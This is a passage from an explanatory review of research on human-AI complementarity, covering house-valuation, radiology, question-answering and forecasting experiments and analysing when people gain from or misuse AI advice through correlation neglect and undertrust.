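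The evidence that ILIV-SHAP explanations help is stronger. With the six-feature model, people improved more with ILIV-SHAP than with SHAP (p = 0.002) or with no explanation (p = 0.010). The abstract of the paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, includes the benefit over SHAP but no claim that the six-feature model was more helpful overall.

However, ILIV-SHAP seems to have hurt people who used the four-feature model. Their error fell by 5.31 points, about one point less than with no explanation. This shortfall accounts for much of the gap between 6.94 and 5.31, the experiment's largest difference. The cause is unclear. Participants might have trusted the four-feature model less because its table showed zeros for Features X and Y, but their final answers were typically no further from its predictions than those of people who saw no explanation. Adding this explanation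 would be risky for a designer who can't tell in advance whether a model has enough complementary value.

Even the significant results may be less certain than they look. In the group with the six-feature model and ILIV-SHAP, 70 people gave 840 answers. The published margin of error is almost exactly what you would get by treating all 840 answers as independent. If some people benefit from an AI much more than others do, the true margin is wider.

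The large difference in complementary value had little effect on people who saw no ILIV-SHAP scores, perhaps because they treated the AI's prediction mainly as a better guess than their own. Across the six groups, participants' final answers tended to be closer to the AI's prediction than to their own first guesses. The distance from the AI's prediction had a lower quartile of about 2–3% of the sale price and an upper quartile of 22–26%. For the distance from first guesses, the quartiles were about 6–8% and 48–61%. Copying either model would give the same accuracy, whatever its complementary value, because the researchers had made the two models equally accurate.

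The stakes were also low, since the difference in complementary value between the two models was worth about 9 cents at the experiment's bonus rate. Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept with complementarity built in, and call for tests in real workplaces, where the person or the AI may have private information.

### A photograph the model never saw

Hemmer and colleagues varied the information given to the person instead of the information given to the model. They trained a model on data from 15,474 houses, using each house's street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. They withheld the photograph of each house from the model, and only some participants saw the photographs.

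Each participant valued 15 detached houses listed at between $195,000 and $2 million. For each house, they gave their own estimate, saw the AI's estimate with an uncertainty range, and then adjusted the AI's estimate as they saw fit. The researchers told them that the AI had not seen photographs. They recruited 120 people and, after removing outliers and prices above the stated maximum, analysed 53 who had not seen the photographs and 48 who had. The table shows average absolute error, which, unlike squared error, counts every dollar of error equally.

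| | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Always choosing the closer estimate | $120,085 | $101,110 |

The photographs reduced people's own error by about $50,800, or 20%. Without photographs, the team's error was about $3,000 lower than that of the AI alone, which was not a significant difference. With photographs, it was about $15,100 lower, so the team achieved complementary performance.

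Photographs helped people improve more on the AI's estimates, but they also reduced how much the AI helped people. The AI reduced people's error by about $91,200 when they had no photographs, compared with $52,500 when they did. A company that wants to help its appraisers would therefore conclude that the group without photographs got more from working with the AI, while a company deciding whether to keep its appraisers would conclude that the group with photographs did.

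The photographs also helped less once people had the AI's advice. They lowered the team's error by $12,100, compared with $50,800 for people working alone. This may be partly because a photograph shows roughly how big a house is and what sort of neighbourhood it is in, and the AI already had the exact size and the street. A model that isn't given an input may still get some of the same information from its other inputs.

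People also missed much of the possible improvement. Always choosing the closer of the two estimates would have put the team's error $42,995 below the AI's without photographs and $61,970 below it with them. Where the person's estimate was closer than the AI's, participants achieved 34% of this possible reduction without photographs and 45% with them. But they also made some good AI estimates worse, which cancelled most of the gain without photographs and almost half of it with them. The rise from 34% to 45% suggests that people were better at judging when to depart from the AI when they had information it lacked. They also knew exactly what information the AI lacked, which users of a real system often don't.

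Hemmer and colleagues describe the photograph as information withheld from the AI, but the AI lacked it in both conditions. The experiment therefore shows the effect of giving people an extra feature, not of removing one from a model. Their model used tabular data, whereas many current models can also process images. If such a model used the photographs and had an error below $148,009, it would outperform the experiment's human-AI team on its own. Withholding the photographs from that model would make the person appear more useful by making the model less accurate.

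The statistical tests are also limited because they compare the participants with a fixed AI error of $163,080, which comes from just 15 houses. Adding participants would make the estimate of the team's error on those houses more precise, but it would not show how the team would do on others.

A second experiment in the same paper created complementarity without withholding anything. Participants classified distorted photographs of objects with one of two image models that received the same pixels. The researchers trained the first model conventionally and the second with people's answers as well as the correct ones, to encourage the second model to correctly classify images that people found hard. Each model made 4 mistakes on the experiment's 15 images. Teams averaged 3.7 mistakes with the first model and 2.2 with the second.

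This is a large effect, but the researchers chose the 15 images so that the models were equally accurate and made different mistakes. The experiment therefore doesn't show which model would have been the better partner on a typical set of images. On the full test set, the conventional model was wrong on 26.66% of images and the other on 33.75%, so training for complementarity can reduce standalone accuracy too.

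### The costs of withholding

The most obvious drawback of withholding features is that the model becomes less accurate. This doesn't matter if a person always combines the output with their own judgement in the right way, but many organisations also want an AI to handle some cases alone. In a fact-checking experiment in *AI Design Sufficient Statistics* (2025), the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people, showing them its full prediction rather than withholding the advice. A model that lacks a useful feature will usually have fewer cases it can safely decide. An organisation could keep a full model for automation and a reduced one for advice, but it would then have to maintain both and explain why their predictions differ.

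Withholding a feature that people already see also prevents the AI from correcting how they use it. For example, the person who underrates size reports a/2 + b, so their error is a/2 + c, which has a mean square of 1.25. If the AI reports c and they add it, they are still wrong by a/2, for a mean squared error of 0.25. An AI that has both a and c could report a/2 + c, and adding that would remove the error.

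An AI trained to predict the person's errors, as Amin and colleagues recommend, would learn to do this. If the person used a correctly, the same training would lead the AI to report c, even if the AI also had a. Training on errors can therefore serve the same purpose as withholding without giving up a feature. COMPLLLM, which Guo and colleagues rewarded for adding to an existing recommendation, is also given the whole text.

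Such training needs records of people's unaided decisions and the true outcomes, but withholding features doesn't. A designer can withhold features from a language model simply by leaving them out of the prompt. Without these records, withholding may be the only practical way to reduce overlap, but the designer then has to guess which features people use well.

That guess can fail if other inputs reveal the withheld feature. Suppose the designer withholds a, the size of the house, but the AI still sees the number of rooms, which has a correlation of 0.8 with size. The AI uses rooms as a substitute for size and reports 0.8 × rooms + c, with rooms measured on the same scale as the other features. Someone who adds this to their own estimate has a squared error of 0.64, compared with 1 if the AI had kept a and 0 if no other input had revealed a. Withholding a raises the complementary value only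 from 0.67 to 0.70. The designer could also withhold the number of rooms, but then the AI would lose any other information that rooms provide about the price.

Leakage helps when people lack the missing feature. If the designer can't give the AI c but can give it a substitute that has a correlation of 0.8 with c, the AI's complementary value is 0.36, compared with 0.67 if it had c and 0 if it had only a. Leakage may also have helped the four-feature model in Ames.

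Withholding a shared feature can even destroy the new information if the two predict the outcome only in combination. In an extreme case from Guo and colleagues, the outcome is whether two coin flips differ. Suppose the person sees the first flip and the AI sees both. The AI can then report the outcome, so the person is always right. A designer might withhold the first flip from the AI to remove the overlap, but a model trained on the second flip alone always reports 50%. Its output no longer contains the second flip, which is all the person needed to be certain. In house prices, a milder example would be a damaged roof that costs more on a larger house. A model without the size could only report the average cost of the damage.

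Finally, the effect of withholding a feature depends on what the user already knows. The AI that reports a + c is worth 1 to the roofer who knows only c, because they can work out the size from it. If the designer withholds a, the AI becomes worth 1 to the person who knows size and age, but worth nothing to the roofer. For someone who knows nothing about the house, its value falls from 2 to 1. A model tailored to experienced staff may therefore be a poor choice for trainees, and it may become outdated as the staff learn.

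Where records exist, complementary value can show which features a group of people fails to use. In the deepfake experiment, Guo and colleagues found that knowing whether a face flickered would add more to people's judgements than to the AI's predictions. The AI apparently used flicker more than people did, so withholding it from the AI would be a mistake. Knowing whether the video showed someone with dark skin added more to the AI's predictions than to people's judgements, which suggests that people relied on it more than the AI did.

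If a designer knows which feature people are missing, the simplest remedy may be to show it to them. Guo and colleagues created much of the human-complementary information in the Ames experiment by hiding the meaning of two columns on the participants' screens. Restoring the labels "year remodelled" and "material and finish" might have helped as much as either model did. Showing people a feature would not help if they can't interpret it even with a label, as with a pattern in the pixels of a scan.

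## Why do people often fail to use what the AI adds?

Experiments suggest that people often use complementary information poorly. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scales, they divided each difference in performance by its standard deviation, giving a statistic called Hedges' g. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

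A team that does worse than its better member has failed to use information it already had, so a lack of complementary information can't explain this shortfall. An ideal decision-maker who sees both judgements never does worse on average than the better one, because they can always copy it.

### Moving part of the way

Human-AI teams did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from one study. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%.

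However, people improved by 14 points on the hotel reviews and by only 9 on the birds. Across the full set of experiments, people also improved more over their own performance when the AI was the stronger of the two (g = 0.74) than when they were (g = 0.46). A simpler explanation is that people tend to get only part of the possible benefit from useful advice. Any improvement is enough to put them ahead of both baselines if they start ahead of the AI, but people who start far behind can improve a lot and still do worse than the AI alone.

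The type of task also mattered. The average effect was negative when teams chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). It was positive when they created open-ended content (g = 0.19), but this average came from only 34 results and was not significantly different from zero. Explanations and confidence levels from the AI made no significant difference.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI. They used AI agents to find studies, read them and extract the results, and the agents keep adding new studies. By October 2026, they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that included the AI alone, teams again did worse than the better member (g = −0.35). The margins of error of the old and new estimates overlap, so the new results don't show that teams have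 become worse.

Teams did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, unlike in the earlier analysis. Both findings are exploratory, because studies that divide the work or provide explanations may differ from others in other ways. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed experiments, which tend not to include the newest models.

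In the deepfake experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, the AI's predictions held about 65% of the available information value, but the judgements of people who saw them held only about 30%. Stating too little confidence doesn't by itself explain this gap. Someone who always moved halfway from 50% towards the AI's probability would still have scored 65%, because an ideal decision-maker could undo the halving. People must have departed from the predictions in less regular ways. Some of the apparent loss may also come from pooling participants who used the confidence scale differently. People made less use of flickering faces than the AI did, for example, so relying more on the AI could have helped there.

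### Counting shared evidence twice

People can misuse advice by ignoring how much of it they already know, or by giving it too little weight. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a model that includes both mistakes. A person and an AI answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely at the start. Their evidence consists of cues, which are separate and equally informative clues to the answer. Capability is the total strength of someone's cues, so twice as many cues means twice the capability. Three other quantities determine how well the person does with the AI:

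- **Overlap** is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.
- **Correlation awareness** is how much of that overlap the person takes into account, from 0 to 1. At 0, they treat the AI's evidence as entirely new, which is complete correlation neglect.
- **Trust** multiplies the weight that the person would otherwise give the AI's evidence. Full trust is 1, and anything lower is undertrust.

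Suppose a person has 50 cues, which make them right 76% of the time. An AI has 20 cues, and the person already has 18 of them, so the overlap is 0.9. A person who fully trusts the AI and is unaware of the overlap adds the AI's evidence to their own, so they count the 18 shared cues twice and the other 34 once.

Counting a cue twice doubles its push towards the right answer but quadruples the variance of its noise. The strength of the combined evidence is the square of the total push divided by the total variance:

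(34 + 2 × 18)² / (34 + 4 × 18) = 70² / 106 ≈ 46.

Without the AI, the person's evidence has a strength of 50² / 50 = 50. The AI has therefore made the person's judgment worse, by as much as losing four cues would, even though it had two cues the person lacked. An ideal decision-maker would have counted each of the 52 cues once.

If the AI has 40 cues and the overlap is still 0.9, the person counts the 36 shared cues twice and the other 18 once. The strength is 90² / 162 = 50, the same as without the AI. At this overlap, an AI with less than 40/50 = 0.8 of the person's capability lowers the strength, and an AI above that threshold raises it. When the person fully trusts the AI and is unaware of the overlap, the general threshold is 2 × overlap − 1, so an AI can only do harm this way if the overlap is above one half.

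There is also an upper threshold, above which the AI does better alone than with the person. Between the two thresholds, the person and the AI do best together. The table gives both thresholds as multiples of the person's capability, for people with no correlation awareness.

| Trust | Overlap | Person alone is best below | AI alone is best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | – | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
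| 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| 0.25 | 0 | – | 2.00 |

The more the person's and the AI's information overlap, the narrower the range in which the team does better than either alone. Lower trust reduces the harm from a weak, redundant AI, because the person gives less weight to the information they are double-counting. But it also lowers the point at which the AI alone does better than the team. Someone who was fully aware of the overlap and fully trusted the AI would avoid both problems, because they would always do at least as well as the better of the two.

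In this model, however, double-counting does fairly little harm to yes-or-no decisions. With full trust, it wastes at most a ninth of the combined evidence, which lowers accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points. A yes-or-no decision depends only on which answer the evidence favors, and counting some of the evidence twice seldom changes that. Double-counting does more harm when the person has to give a number. In the house example, counting size twice cancels the whole benefit of learning about the roof.

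### Giving the advice too little weight

Undertrust can do enough harm that a person with the AI's help is less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose the person has 50 cues and the AI has 150 different ones. The person alone is right 76% of the time, the AI alone is right 89.0% of the time, and an ideal decision-maker with all 200 cues would be right 92.1% of the time. A person who gives the AI's evidence a quarter of the proper weight is right 87.2% of the time, which is 11 points better than working alone but still worse than the AI. This matches the pattern in the meta-analyses, and it can occur even when the person and the AI share no cues.

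Kong and colleagues estimated the model's quantities from ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first answered alone and stated their confidence. They then saw a response from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b and gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with AI. With GPT-4o, they reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. With Llama, they reached 79.5%, about the same as Llama alone (78.7%). Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so these scores don't reliably show how today's models would compare with their users.

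Workers gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the ideal weight. The overlap between their evidence and the AI's was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, although it was about 0.2 in mathematics. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect, but with so little shared evidence, they couldn't show how aware workers were of the overlap.

Distrust may not fully explain why workers gave the AI's responses so little weight. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence on each question by how often it was right over up to 50 attempts. The workers saw only one response, so they couldn't tell a question the AI nearly always got right from one it got right half the time. Even someone who trusted the AI appropriately would have given that response less weight than the full record deserved.

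To estimate how much accuracy is lost to undertrust, Kong and colleagues simulated a simple rule. When the worker and the AI disagreed, it chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, while the workers chose it in 70%, and accuracy rose from 85.1% to 87.7%. That is still slightly below GPT-4o alone, so the workers' stated confidence was of little use to the rule. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers, who, unlike the rule, could read the model's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

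### Radiologists with an AI and a patient history

Overlap is likely to be higher when a person and an AI examine the same image. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 professional radiologists, who estimated the probability of conditions from chest X-rays. For some patients, they saw only the X-ray. For others, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. The averaged judgements of five specialists served as the correct answer for each patient.

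The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions with a radiologist's estimates was more accurate than 86% of them, so each contained useful information that the other lacked. Yet seeing the predictions didn't significantly improve the radiologists' average performance. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average gap between their estimates and the correct answer by 4.0%. This comparison may favour the history somewhat, because the specialists who determined the correct answer had seen it too.

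Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's. This made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when the AI was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that a condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where 1 would be correct for both. But underweighting the AI can't explain why its advice did harm, because a radiologist who adjusts too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the best estimate. To do worse on average, radiologists must sometimes have adjusted their estimates too far or in the wrong direction.

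People can fail to use what the AI adds because of correlation neglect, which means treating its estimate as independent evidence when it relies on information they have already considered. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist and the AI each put one patient's probability at 30% because of the same faint shadow. The AI has added nothing, so the radiologist should stay at 30%. But because 30% is well above the usual 10%, a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will raise their own. Giving the AI's estimate full weight would raise it to 62%, while using the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated would raise it to about 40%.

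When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average. A model in which they underweighted the AI but accounted for the evidence they shared with it predicted that they would lower their estimates. The best-fitting model combined underweighting with a complete failure to account for this overlap. It explains the harm from uncertain AI predictions, which underweighting alone does not, but Agarwal and colleagues had not preregistered the comparison of models.

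A single weight on the AI's evidence may still be too simple. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people for the probability that the person in a photograph was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's verdict of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21" and could revise their answer. The study collected 60,252 pairs of answers.

Suppose the AI is right three times out of four. By Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a probability, someone who is 50% sure should move 25 points towards the AI's answer. Someone who is 95% sure should move only about 9 points when the AI disagrees. Participants instead moved more when the AI contradicted a confident judgement than when they were unsure. They hardly moved when it confirmed a confident judgement.

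Kovach and colleagues told about half the participants how accurate the AI was and how they had trained it, and the same patterns appeared in both groups. A version of the model that Agarwal and colleagues used predicted people's revisions worse than two alternatives did. Estimates such as "a quarter of the ideal weight" are therefore averages over quite different reactions. People may need to rely on the AI more when they are unsure and less when they have good reason to be confident. Telling them to trust it more in general would not achieve this.

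### Reminding people what the model can't see

Someone who doesn't know what information an AI had can't tell which parts of its advice are new. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, tested whether reminders would help. They asked 664 people to value houses in Ames from eight features and a model's predicted price. The model lacked three of these features: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and the rating of materials and finish.

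One group received no reminders. Another learned at the start which features the model lacked. A third received the same information and saw those features highlighted for every house. All participants first practised on 12 houses, with the true price shown after each guess, and then valued another 12 without feedback.

Experienced house-browsers often disregarded the model's price, and one explained that its predictions "were missing information". With repeated reminders, their estimates more closely followed a combination of the model's price and the features the model lacked, while less experienced people gave more weight to the rating of materials and finish.

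Neither kind of reminder significantly improved accuracy, however. On average, participants' estimates were closer to the true price than the model's by the following amounts:

| Reminders | Improvement on the model's error |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| At the start only | $15,560 |
| At the start and for every house | $20,226 |

The single reminder increased the errors of less experienced people. They may have learned to adjust the model's price but not by how much. Repeated reminders seemed to prevent this.

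Reminders could help only a little in this experiment, because feedback during practice had already taught people in every group to use the two most informative missing features. These were also easy to find, since the screen showed only eight features. Reminders might matter more for a doctor who has to read a long patient record and rarely learns the true diagnosis, but the experiment didn't test this. It also had no group that worked without the model, so it can't show how much of the model's information people used.

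### Choosing which features to show

When a case has dozens of features, people may overlook the ones that matter. An algorithm could highlight a few features instead of giving a prediction. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) shows that which features are best to highlight depends on how people interpret the selection. A naive reader takes the highlighted features at face value, while a sophisticated reader also draws conclusions from which features the algorithm highlighted and which it left out.

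Suppose a second bathroom adds either 0 or 1 to a house's value and a view adds either 0 or 5, with all four combinations equally likely. The algorithm can show only one feature. It shows the bathroom when exactly one feature adds value, and the view otherwise. A sophisticated reader who knows this rule can always work out both values. For example, if they see that the bathroom adds 1, the view must add 0.

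Naive readers fill in the missing feature with its average. When they see only the bathroom, they guess 2.5 for the view, for a squared error of 6.25. When they see only the view, they guess 0.5 for the bathroom, for an error of 0.25. Their average error is 3.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the view. A larger gap between the view's two values would make the clever rule even worse for them. Guo and Spiess also give an example of the opposite problem, where the best rule for naive readers falls far short of what sophisticated readers could achieve.

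They recommend designing for naive readers, since a sophisticated reader given the same rule never does worse on average than a naive one. For independent yes-or-no features, the best rule for a naive reader is to show the most surprising values in each case. A fixed set would show the same features every time, even when their values were what anyone would have guessed.

Guo and Spiess simulated readers with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. When the algorithm could show up to ten features, choosing them separately for each home cut the naive reader's loss by more than half compared with using the same set for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 features other than price. More information can mislead a reader who fills in the gaps with averages. For example, a reader who learns that a house is old will probably assume it is in poor condition, which is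 a mistake if the owners have just renovated it.

This test used only simulated readers, which had exact information about how the features were related. Real people misjudge such relationships, and highlighting a feature doesn't show them how much it matters.

### Matching the remedy to the mistake

Highlighting helps people notice evidence they would otherwise overlook. The ILIV-SHAP explanations that Guo and colleagues tested serve a similar purpose, though they helped with only one of the two models. Neither method directly corrects undertrust. People who trust the AI too little need good reasons to rely on it, such as its record on similar cases. If nobody knows how good the AI is, they first need true outcomes to compare its outputs with.

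To counter correlation neglect, a designer can reduce the overlap by training the AI to predict what people miss, or tell people which evidence the AI has already used. Raising trust without doing either can make people less accurate. For example, when the overlap is 0.9 and people have no correlation awareness, an AI between 0.6 and 0.8 times as capable as they are helps them at half trust but reduces their accuracy at full trust.

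If people can't learn to combine the evidence, an organisation can withhold the advice. Kong and colleagues propose hiding the AI's output when its capability is below the lower threshold, showing it between the two thresholds, and letting the AI decide alone above the upper one. But for yes-or-no decisions where people fully trust the AI, hiding a weak AI's output or letting a strong AI decide alone would gain little, because double-counting lowers accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The case for automation is stronger when people undertrust the AI. On ChatBench, for example, GPT-4o alone was 3.3 points more accurate than the workers it advised.

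Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each patient's case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. In most cases, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who hadn't seen its prediction. Radiologists with AI advice were rarely the best choice, but would have been in many more cases if they had combined the evidence correctly.

The fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) instead supports showing people the AI's full prediction in uncertain cases. The radiologists and the AI read the same X-ray, so overlap in their information may explain the difference, though the two experiments also had different participants and tasks. Before hiding an AI's uncertain predictions, a hospital would need to compare its own doctors' decisions with and without them.

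## Do people and current AI models make different errors?

Better ways of using advice help only if the AI adds information that people lack. In medicine and in checking AI outputs, people and AI models each get some cases right that the other gets wrong, although they share more mistakes than they would by chance. The evidence from forecasting is harder to interpret. Many of these studies used models that have since been replaced, so their dates matter.

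### GPT-5 and human forecasters

Byun and Wilder proved that a person who is unsure of an AI's quality can use it more safely when its errors don't rise and fall with their own. They then checked whether real errors are like that, using two sets of human forecasts:

- **ForecastBench** is a benchmark of questions about future events, drawn from prediction markets and regularly published data series. Byun and Wilder compared its expert forecasters with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 181 questions.
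- **TESS** is a programme that runs survey experiments in social science. People had forecast the effects found in 43 of its experiments from 2016 to 2022, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, forecast the same effects.

The error correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 on TESS. Byun and Wilder tried to lower the correlation by changing the models' instructions. In the table, the combined error is the mean squared error after their cautious rule adds some of the AI's forecast to the human one. The first row gives the error of the human forecasts alone, after the researchers rescaled them to best fit the outcomes.

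| Instruction to the AI | ForecastBench: error correlation | ForecastBench: combined error | TESS: error correlation | TESS: combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Human forecasts alone) | – | 0.154 | – | 0.00524 |
| Make a forecast | 0.963 | 0.154 | 0.216 | 0.00510 |
| Estimate the human error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.154 | 0.175 | 0.00520 |
| Take a contrarian view | 0.498 | 0.153 | −0.338 | 0.00490 |
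| Reason differently from your first attempt | 0.966 | 0.154 | 0.213 | 0.00519 |
| Reason differently from the human forecasters | 0.985 | 0.154 | – | – |
| Ignore the background information | 0.967 | 0.154 | – | – |

The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of strategy and dataset, when GPT-5-mini took a contrarian view on TESS. In that case, the combined forecasts had 6.5% less error than the human forecasts alone. In their simulations, Byun and Wilder gave the AI half of its estimated best weight, which captures three quarters of the possible gain. If they did the same here, the best weight would have reduced the error by about 9%.

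The contrarian prompt instructed the model to forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. An AI that simply reversed each human forecast would also have a lower error correlation, but it would add no information. GPT-5-mini's contrarian forecasts did add a little information, even though they were less accurate than its ordinary ones.

Telling GPT-5 to ignore the question's background and the rules for resolving it is the closest of these strategies to withholding a feature, and it left the correlation at 0.97. GPT-5 had probably learned much of the background in training anyway, so the instruction may have removed very little information.

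A combination of human and AI forecasts that helps on some topics may not help on a new one. Byun and Wilder fitted a weighted combination to all topics but one, then tested it on the topic left out. When that topic was attitudes to immigration, the squared error was six times that of a combination fitted to immigration experiments, but when it was message framing, the two errors were almost equal. These estimates are rough because the 43 experiments are split across ten topics, an average of about four each.

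### Why the ForecastBench correlation is so high

Two forecasters with nothing in common can have an error correlation of 0.96, so the 0.96 correlation between GPT-5's errors and the experts' doesn't show that they think almost identically.

Suppose two people forecast a long series of coin flips without talking to each other. Each gives probabilities of heads that scatter randomly around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Both forecasts are about 50 points too low when the coin lands heads and about 50 points too high when it lands tails. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors, while each person's scatter contributes only 0.01. The error correlation is therefore 0.25/0.26, or 0.96.

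When two people forecast the same uncertain events, their errors both include the part of the outcome that neither could predict, which makes the errors more correlated. Byun and Wilder's theory instead concerns how much the forecasts vary together among questions that had the same outcome. This quantity is zero for the two people forecasting coin flips. The 0.96 appears to be the ordinary correlation between errors, so it doesn't show that ForecastBench violates the condition in their theory.

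The human experts' forecasts in the ForecastBench data were surprisingly inaccurate, with a mean squared error of 0.514 before rescaling. Someone who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. Even forecasts unrelated to the outcomes would score at most 0.5 if their average matched the average outcome, because forecasts and outcomes each have a variance of at most 0.25. The experts' forecasts must therefore have been much too high or too low overall, or have tended to be higher for events that did not happen than for events that did. GPT-5's ordinary forecasts had an error of 0.451, and asking it for an "unreasonable" contrarian forecast reduced this to 0.216.

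Byun and Wilder's appendix describes the data but doesn't explain these figures. "Yes" and "no" may have been swapped in either the forecasts or the outcomes, which would make good forecasts look terrible, make contrarian ones look better, and increase the error correlation. Alternatively, the experts and GPT-5 may both have been badly wrong in the same direction on many questions.

The combined error avoids the problem of shared outcomes because it directly measures how much the AI's forecasts improve on the human ones. On ForecastBench, adding GPT-5's forecasts hardly changed this error. But in the simulations, the cautious rule gave no weight to the AI's forecasts whenever they were negatively related to what the human forecasts had left unexplained. If the data were reversed, useful forecasts from GPT-5 would have this negative relationship, and the rule would discard them. The ForecastBench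 results are therefore weak evidence about how much GPT-5 could add to the experts' forecasts.

The TESS results don't have this problem, and they agree with an earlier finding. Byun and Wilder note that Hewitt and colleagues, who collected the human forecasts, found in 2024 that people and language models each had independent information about the true effects.

### Radiologists and image models

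The five image models that Guo and colleagues tested each added information to radiologists' reports, and the reports added information to each model's predictions. The researchers trained the models on 12,228 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and used 12,229 others to estimate how much information each source added.

Reducing the reports to three labels may have made the models look more useful than they were, but it can only have made the radiologists look less useful. We can therefore be more confident that the radiologists add something to the models than that the models add something to the radiologists. But the results don't show whether the radiologists knew something about the patient that wasn't in the scan or read the scan better than the models did.

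Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a test of whether experts know something that a set of algorithms doesn't. Imagine two patients with identical X-rays, one ill and one healthy. An algorithm that sees only the X-rays has to give both patients the same prediction. A doctor who can tell such patients apart more often than chance must have other information. Real X-rays are never identical, so the test uses groups of patients who look alike to the algorithms:

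1. Choose the algorithms to compare with the expert.
2. Divide the cases into groups within which no algorithm's predictions have more than a very weak relationship with the outcome.
3. Check whether the expert's predictions are related to the outcome within each group.

If an expert's predictions correlate with the outcome within a group of cases that look alike to the algorithms, the expert can improve on the algorithms. Let C be the covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcome within the group, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Alur and colleagues prove that a straight-line rule based on the expert's prediction has a squared error at least 4C² lower than that of any of the algorithms, apart from a small allowance for cases that are only approximately alike. The factor of 4 arises because the rule reduces squared error by C² divided by the variance of the expert's predictions,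 and the variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4.

They applied the test to eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists, using 500 chest X-rays. A majority vote of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. The radiologists and the algorithms were about equally good overall at diagnosing atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms diagnosed atelectasis in the same 148 patients (29.6% of the total), so their verdicts couldn't distinguish these patients from one another. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not.

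| | Correct among the 106 with atelectasis | Correct among the 42 without it | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm in this group, as measured by the correlation between verdicts and correct answers. This measure is zero for anyone who gives every patient the same verdict. By the number of correct verdicts, two radiologists were ahead by one patient and the third was behind by nine. Handing these patients to a radiologist would therefore not have reduced mistakes by much, if at all.

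The radiologists' verdicts were still informative. When the first radiologist said that atelectasis was absent, it was absent in 18 of 35 patients. When they said it was present, it was absent in only 24 of 113. Using these proportions as the probabilities for each patient would give a mean squared error of 0.187, compared with 0.203 for giving all 148 patients the same probability, an improvement of 8%. The practical value of this improvement depends on the consequences of each decision, and would be greatest where false alarms do the most harm.

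Two features of the study favour the radiologists. Other radiologists decided the correct answers, so a misreading that is common in the profession would count as correct. The algorithms also gave only yes-or-no verdicts, and any probabilities behind those verdicts might have separated some of the 148 patients. The three radiologists saw only the X-ray, so their advantage was a capability asymmetry that a better algorithm might remove. Results were similar for two other conditions, and there was too little data to tell for another two.

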